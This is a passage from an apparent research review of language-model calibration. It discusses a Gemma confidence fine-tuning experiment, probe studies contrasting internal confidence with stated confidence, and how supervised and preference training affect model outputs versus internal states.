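The failure with shuffled targets shows that Gemma learned more than a new format. But after training it almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% were right 22% of the time and those given 95% were right 77% of the time, so its output was informative but badly polarised. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would have improved the Brier score from about 0.21 to 0.17. The polarisation came largely from the training data, in which 85% of the questions had a success rate of 0% or 100%.

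Cacioli interprets the original weakness as a "readout failure", citing the internal probes and the three mechanism studies. The planned experiment neither supports nor refutes this interpretation. As he explains, it failed because the model saw almost no examples of when to state low confidence, and a model with excellent internal estimates could have failed the same way.

The later success fits his reading, but it also fits Gemma having learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. The probe's 0.84 is better evidence that the information existed beforehand, although the probe was also trained on graded answers to 2,000 questions. The result may not generalise far, because it comes from one small model, one training run and an analysis chosen after the first had failed. Training also changed the answers themselves. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points on trivia and rose by 23 on MMLU, perhaps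 partly because the answer format changed.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a larger gain across several models and datasets. Before training, stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy, while the trained estimates reached 0.73. But a probe trained along with the model produced the trained estimates, so the study doesn't show that the model could have stated them in its output.

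### What a probe can't settle

Information that a probe finds may have no effect on what the model says. Kumaran and colleagues could read both correctness and confidence from the token after the line break, but steering and patching that token had no effect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) draws the same distinction. Its probes could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence acted more like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible. Not everything a probe can extract should be called the model's belief, especially when the behavioural tests of latent belief give mixed results.

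The models that these confidence studies examined internally are also fairly small, with 3 to 31 billion parameters, and their weights are public. The leading closed models may work differently, and outside researchers can't run the same interventions on them. Most of the experiments used short factual questions. The Magistral results suggest that in a model that reasons at length, the evaluation may be spread over thousands of tokens.

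The main gap in the evidence on RLHF's effect is the lack of comparisons between training stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. On a test of recalling information from the prompt, a probe's accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.95 after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. Failures in the model's output fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 at that stage and hardly changed during preference training. The study didn't measure stated confidence.

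*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a clearer example of training that changes a model's output more than the information behind it. After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, some models gave the same verdict every time, but a probe fitted before that training could still read their internal state. Preference training might flatten stated confidence in a similar way. Researchers could test this by comparing pretrained, supervised and RLHF-tuned versions of one model, as Zhao and colleagues propose, and looking for changes in both the stored evaluation and the components that turn it into a number.
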